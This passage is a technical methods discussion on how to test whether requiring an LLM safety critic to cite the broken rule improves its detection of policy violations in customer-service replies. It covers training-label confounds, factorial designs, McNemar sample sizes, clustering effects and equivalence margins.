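Some critics learn from pairs that contain a rejected reply and its correction. For the kettle, the correction might replace the last sentence with "We'll refund your £35 once the warehouse has inspected the kettle." Both critics need the same pairs. If the person who writes corrections for the citing critic knows which rule was broken, they will probably change only the offending sentence. Someone who knows only that the reply is bad may also rewrite the apology and the return instructions. The citing critic would then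 have clearer examples, and its advantage might come entirely from those examples rather than from the rule numbers.

A verdict-only critic trained on the same pairs as the citing critic still gets some information about the rule. If the two replies in a pair differ only in one sentence about a refund, the difference shows where the violation is without naming rule 4. Rule numbers may therefore add less to paired replies than to unpaired ones, and researchers should test them on both before concluding that rule labels are useless.

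### How rule labels enter Li and colleagues' training

Removing rule labels from a training recipe can take more than deleting a number from the answers. Li and colleagues train their guardrail on four objectives at once:

- write the correct answer, such as "unsafe, policy 4"
- predict a written explanation that leads to that answer
- match the internal state of a model that has just read the explanation
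- retain, in the hidden steps, a summary of the user's intent and the relevant clauses

A larger model, Qwen3-32B, generated the explanations and summaries from the correct verdict and the numbers of the broken rules. The rule labels therefore influence all four objectives. If "policy 4" were deleted from the answer, the explanation and summary would still point to that rule. A proper verdict-only version would need new explanations from a teacher model given only the verdict, and even that model would often infer the right rule.

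The researchers removed each objective in turn. They also separately removed the two parts of the third objective, one that matches internal states at the start of the verdict and one that matches them at the end of each stage of reasoning. None of these ablations removes the rule labels while keeping the verdicts. Removing the match at the start of the verdict caused a drop of nearly 20 points, but this doesn't measure the value of rule labels either, because the internal state there may well contain the rule but also contains whatever else the model learned from the explanation.

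### Changing the rules and recomputing the labels

Training can also push a critic to read the rules without asking it to cite any. *SingGuard* trains its guardrail on the same content under different versions of the rules, recomputing the correct label each time. The versions widen or narrow a rule, add an exemption, or change what evidence of intent it requires. In the shop, rule 4 might gain the words "unless the item arrived broken", and the label on the kettle reply would change from "violation" to "no violation". In some training examples, the only rule shown is irrelevant to the content, so the guardrail is trained on the same situation that the deletion test creates.

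The correct verdict on the same reply varies with the rules, so a critic has to read them to learn these labels, even if it never names one. A guardrail trained on the corpus that Li and colleagues describe has less need to read the list to reach a verdict. About 19,000 of the 40,000 examples come from general safety datasets, and the list for an unsafe example always includes the rule it breaks. A request for help making illegal drugs is therefore unsafe under every list the guardrail sees with it. For these examples, the guardrail could learn the verdict from the request alone and would need the list only to find the rule's number.

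That may be why the guardrail usually cited the right rule but barely changed its verdicts when Sadhu and colleagues made the rule permissive. It also means rule labels could help a lot with one training set and very little with another.

*SingGuard* reports accuracy under changing rules of 64.65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, and 74.15% for the finished guardrail in its slowest mode, which reasons through the rules before answering. The guardrail had trained on about three million examples, more than a million of them with written reasoning, and had learned to name the rule that the content triggered. The 9.5-point gain therefore combines the effects of recomputed labels, citation, reasoning and a lot of extra training.

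Separating recomputed labels from citation takes four critics, all trained on the same number of examples. In two of them, the edits to the rules change some of the correct verdicts. In the other two, the edits change only the wording. One critic in each pair also learns the rule numbers. The results might look like this, again at a false-alarm rate of 10% and with every critic writing only a verdict:

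| Edits to the rules | Trained on verdicts | Trained on rules and verdicts | Gain from rule labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the wording only | 70% | 76% | 6 points |
| Change some verdicts | 77% | 78% | 1 point |

These results would mean that most of the benefit of rule labels disappears once the verdicts depend on the list. A team that already recomputed its verdicts to match the list could then leave the rule numbers out of the training answers. It would probably still have to collect them, because someone editing rule 4 to make the kettle reply acceptable has to know that the reply breaks rule 4.

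## One experiment that combines the controls

A small team can run most of these comparisons on one set of replies. At the Gemini 2.5 Flash prices given earlier, judging 3,500 replies 25 times each would cost less than $100. Labeling them would take more than 230 hours in total if two people each spent two minutes on every reply. The size of the experiment therefore depends on how many replies people can read, and adding another critic costs little. Comparing training recipes belongs in a separate project because it requires several trained models.

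### A precedent with four factors

Kumar and colleagues ran a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several changes, on 166 answers from RAGTruth. They varied whether the judge was given the user's question, the source passages, and a list of requirements defining what counts as an error. They also varied whether the judge was a language model or a small program that checks whether the source supports each claim. These four factors made 16 combinations. The researchers measured each factor's contribution by its Shapley value, which is the average change it makes over every order in which the factors could be added.

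For the language-model judge, the source accounted for the whole 32.2-percentage-point gain in recall. The requirements mainly reduced false alarms, by 3.59 complaints per clean answer.

The researchers calculated this decomposition after a prediction failed. They had committed to a ranking of all four factors, with the source first and the type of judge contributing almost nothing, but the type of judge contributed 18.1 points of recall and the source 10.5. Without a source, the small program labels every claim unsupported, so it finds every error but also raises 9.45 false complaints per clean answer. The researchers then dropped the type of judge and recalculated. The new result is plausible, but it's still a hypothesis that another experiment would need to test, and the false-alarm figures come from only 33 clean answers.

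Comparing hits at a fixed false-alarm rate would have stopped the small program from earning credit for flagging everything. A team should also publish dated predictions. Kumar and colleagues kept theirs in a private repository, so readers can't check them.

### Replies and critics

Suppose the shop takes 3,500 customer messages from its logs, favouring difficult ones such as refund demands, and sends each to one of five assistants. If a fifth of the replies break a rule, the team gets 700 real violations and 2,800 clean replies. Weng and colleagues similarly drew half of the sample from their main benchmark from ambiguous cases, because these made up only about 10% of the benchmark. Since the shop's sample favours difficult messages, the hit rates may not match those for its ordinary traffic.

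Two people label every reply without seeing any critic's output, deciding whether it breaks a rule before they say which. Four versions of one model then judge the replies, with hidden reasoning turned off:

| Critic | What it writes | Runs per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only | The verdict; a later message asks which rule applies | 10 |
| Verdict-first | The verdict, then the most relevant rule | 5 |
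| Free explanation | What it notices about the reply, then the verdict | 5 |
| Citation-first | The most relevant rule, copied in full, then the verdict | 5 |

The free explanation gets the same token limit as the copied rule. The verdict-only critic runs ten times instead of five, so the team can measure jitter by comparing two sets of five runs. Filler and random-rule critics would be easy to add, but the team should treat their results as exploratory.

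### Order of work

1. Publish a dated plan that gives the false-alarm rate, the comparisons, the smallest gain that matters and the number of violations.
2. Write the prompts using planted violations, then fix the prompts and the model version.
3. Label the first 100 real violations and run the critics on them. Have a script report how often the critics disagree, without reporting which one is ahead, and use that figure to correct the planned number.
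4. Finish labelling.
5. Run all the critics on all the replies over a few days, in a random order that mixes the versions. If one version ran a week after another, a change to the hosted model could look like an effect of citation.
6. Set the cut-offs and calculate the main result once.
7. Run the deletion tests on the verdict-only and citation-first critics.

The team stops collecting replies when it reaches the planned number of violations, and does not look at hit rates before then. Checking repeatedly and stopping when the results look favorable produces false positives unless the test allows for it. Kotawala (2026) calculated in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that a test that stays valid whenever the researcher stops would need about 2.15 times as many items on one large benchmark. If the money runs out early, the team should report the results it has and how large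 a gain it could have detected.

### The main outcome and the citation score

The main outcome is each critic's hit rate on the real violations when it flags 10% of clean replies. The team splits the replies into two halves, sets each critic's cut-off using the clean replies in one half, and applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves. This uses every clean reply to set a cut-off without testing any reply against a cut-off it helped set.

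The planned comparisons come in a fixed order:

- citation-first against verdict-only, to see whether requiring a citation before the verdict improves detection
- citation-first against free explanation, to see whether naming a rule adds anything to thinking aloud
- verdict-first against verdict-only, to see whether the instruction is enough
- the effect of deleting the gold rule in the citation-first critic against its effect in the verdict-only critic

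The team scores justification separately, and only on violations that both the citation-first and verdict-only critics caught, which are the easier ones. Suppose both critics catch the same 220 violations, and the citation-first critic names the gold rule in 200 of them, or 91%. If it catches another 48 alone and names the gold rule in 25 of those, its score over everything it caught is 84%. The 91% is the right figure for comparing the critics, but an auditor who will read all the citations needs the 84%.

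### How many violations

The number depends on the gain the team wants to detect, d, and on the share of violations that exactly one of the two critics catches, p. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain with a two-sided test at the 5% level, it is:

n = (1.96√p + 0.84√(p − d²))² / d²

The 1.96 sets how strong the evidence must be, and the 0.84 supplies the 80% chance. As in McNemar's test, only the violations on which the critics disagree count, which is why p matters so much. Here are some rounded values:

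| Gain to detect | p = 0.10 | p = 0.15 | p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 76 | 115 | 190 |
| 5 points | 310 | 470 | 780 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,300 | 2,180 |

Jitter raises p, so averaging several runs of each critic can reduce the number of violations needed.

Kotawala tested a nearly identical formula on three pairs of models with known results. He repeatedly drew samples of the recommended size, and McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of them. He also found that three of the five ordinary power calculators he tried give half the correct sample size if the user enters the two hit rates and then applies a common correction for paired data.

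Even the correct formula gives only a minimum sample size, because it treats the cut-offs as known. Near a false-alarm rate of 10%, an error of one point in that rate changes the hit rate by about two points for critics like those in the earlier example. If the critics also disagree on 6% of clean replies, and the set has four clean replies for every violation, the number of violations needed rises from 470 to about 700, so the shop collects 3,500 replies. The 6% is a guess that the pilot should check.

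Seven hundred violations are too few for some comparisons. In the earlier invented results, the citing critic beat the free-explanation critic by only two points. With p at 0.15, detecting a difference that small would take about 2,900 violations, before any allowance for the cut-offs.

Weng and colleagues gave 500 cases to their main judge and planned for 200 usable cases from each of the others, enough to show whether an effect was in the same direction. The shop could cover more than one model in a similar way, using the full set on the critic it plans to deploy and a smaller set on two others.

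### Violations that resemble one another

Like McNemar's test, the formula assumes that violations are independent. If one assistant always breaks rule 4 with the sentence "Your refund will be on your card by Friday", fifty such replies tell the team little more than one does. The design effect says how many times more violations it needs:

design effect = 1 + (violations per group − 1) × similarity

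Similarity here is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if the gap between the critics varies as much within a group as across the whole set and 1 if the gap is identical throughout each group. Suppose the correlation is 0.02 for violations of the same rule. Then 700 violations spread evenly over 35 rules provide as much information as about 510 independent ones, but only as much as about 210 if they are spread evenly over six rules.

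The effect can be much larger. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, the simple formula gave a required sample of 432 questions. The gap between the two models came largely from particular subjects, and accounting for that raised the requirement to 13,621.

The team must allow for this only if it wants to draw conclusions about rules in general. It would then be treating its six rules as a sample of possible rules, and six is too small a sample. If it cares only about those six, it can treat them as fixed and report the result for each. The same goes for the assistants that wrote the replies.

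Repeated runs don't add violations to the sample either. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran each of 36 coding tasks 13 times. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, and at 12.4, 13 runs gave barely more information than one. The paper therefore based its statistical tests on the 36 tasks.

The remedy is again to resample whole groups. Weng and colleagues resampled whole cases with all their verdicts, and the shop should resample whole replies with all of theirs. For a general claim, it should also resample whole rules, then whole assistants, and report the widest range. With few groups, it's worth leaving out one rule at a time to see whether a single rule produces the gain.

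### Interactions and multiple comparisons

An interaction means that the effect of one change depends on another. In the factorial experiment, stating the requirements raised recall by 1.5 points when the judge had the source and lowered it by 10.7 points when it didn't, an interaction of 12.2 points. Kumar and colleagues had predicted that the gain with the source would be at least twice the gain without it. Because recall fell without the source, that ratio couldn't be tested properly, whatever the result with the source. Predicting a difference between the two effects is better.

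Interactions take a lot of data to detect. Suppose the shop wants to know whether citing helps more with substantive violations than with surface errors, and has equal numbers of each. Detecting a five-point difference between the two gains takes about four times as many violations as detecting a five-point overall gain, or roughly 1,900 if p is 0.15. The deletion comparison needs fewer violations because each reply is used in every condition, but it still needs about twice as many as a simple comparison with the same amount of disagreement.

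The choice of scale can also create an interaction. Suppose citing the rule raises hits from 60% to 67% on subtle violations and from 90% to 93% on blatant ones. The gain in percentage points is larger for subtle violations, but at equal false-alarm rates, d' rises by about 0.19 in both cases.

Running several tests raises the chance of a false positive. With five independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one is 23%. To limit this risk, the team tests the comparisons in a fixed order, each at the 5% level, and moves to the next only if it finds a difference. Once a comparison shows no difference, all later ones are exploratory. A team that prefers no fixed order can use Holm's method, which applies the strictest threshold to the smallest p-value and a looser one to each larger p-value in turn. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that applies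 Holm's method to every comparison, including any a researcher might want to leave out.

### When no difference means no effect

Suppose the team tests only 150 violations and finds that citing adds one point. With p at 0.15, the 95% range runs from about −5 to 7 points. The result isn't significant, but the range includes gains that the shop would want. Before concluding that citing has no worthwhile effect, the team must first set an equivalence margin, which is the largest effect it would consider too small to matter.

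The standard equivalence test is a pair of one-sided tests, one against a gain as large as the margin and one against an equally large loss. The critics count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lies within the margin. With 470 violations, known cut-offs and the same one-point gain, that interval runs from about −2 to 4 points, so the critics count as equivalent with a five-point margin but not with a three-point one.

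Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had stated a margin in advance. He gives a formula for the number of items such a claim needs:

n = ((1.645 + 0.84) × √p / margin)²

With p at 0.15 and a margin of five points, this gives about 370 violations. But the test has to rule out differences beyond the margin in both directions, so when the true difference is zero, 370 violations give only about a 60% chance of success, not the 80% Singh intends. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 corrects this and raises the requirement to about 510 violations for a five-point margin and 1,430 for three points. Uncertain cut-offs and violations that resemble each other also raise the number needed.

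The margin should depend on how much a missed violation would harm the shop. A wide margin makes equivalence easy to claim. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, used a ten-point margin and found all 12 models tested equivalent across the two languages, although McNemar's test detected differences of up to 4.8 points for four of them. That margin suited the benchmark's broad difficulty bands, but it would hide any gain a citation is likely to bring. Researchers should also choose the margin before seeing the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins found afterward only as limits on how large the effect could be, which is reasonable.

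Many verdicts can change even when hit rates are equivalent. Singh found 145 cases in which two models had identical accuracy on a benchmark, and in 128 of them the models answered different questions correctly.

### What each pattern of results would mean

All the comparisons in this table are at the same false-alarm rate unless it says otherwise. "Equivalent" means within the margin set in advance.

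| Citation-first against verdict-only | Other results | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| More hits | Also beats free explanation; deleting the gold rule changes more of its verdicts | Naming the rule probably improves detection |
| More hits | Equivalent to free explanation | Thinking aloud is enough; citations are optional |
| More hits | Neither better than nor equivalent to free explanation | Requiring a citation helps, for an unknown reason |
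| More hits | Verdict-first does equally well | The instruction to cite is enough |
| More hits on planted violations, equivalent on real ones | | The gain comes from how the violations were planted |
| Equivalent | More hits and more false alarms at each critic's own threshold | The requirement only makes the critic flag more |
| Equivalent | Citations are accurate, and deletion affects both critics alike | Citations help auditors but not detection; ask for them after the verdict |
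| Equivalent | Deletion changes more of the citing critic's verdicts | No gain under today's rules, but possibly fewer mistakes when the rules change |
| Significantly more hits, but within the margin | | A real gain that is too small to matter |
| Fewer hits | Many misses cite the wrong rule | An early citation probably misleads the critic |
| Neither different nor equivalent | | No conclusion; collect more violations |

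The results may also differ between models. If citing helps the shop's own critic but not the other two, the shop can still have its critic cite rules, but it has no evidence that citing helps critic models in general.

### The cheapest version

The smallest useful version of the experiment compares two critics. The shop runs a verdict-only critic and a citation-required critic, in the format it would deploy, on 3,500 unlabelled replies. It sets the cut-offs so that each critic flags the same number, say 700, breaking ties at random. People then judge only the replies that exactly one critic flagged, without knowing which one.

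With the rates assumed above, each critic would flag about 137 replies that the other doesn't. Suppose 64 of the citing critic's 137 are violations, compared with 41 of the verdict-only critic's. Since each critic flagged 700 replies, the citing critic finds 23 more violations and raises 23 fewer false alarms. A split this uneven would arise by chance less than once in a hundred experiments. Two people could read the 274 replies in about 18 hours altogether, instead of more than 230.

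This design fixes the number of flags instead of the false-alarm rate. It gives no hit rate, because nobody counts the violations that both critics caught or missed. It tests whether requiring a citation improves detection, but not why. Adding a free-explanation critic would begin to explain why, but would mean reading perhaps another few hundred replies.
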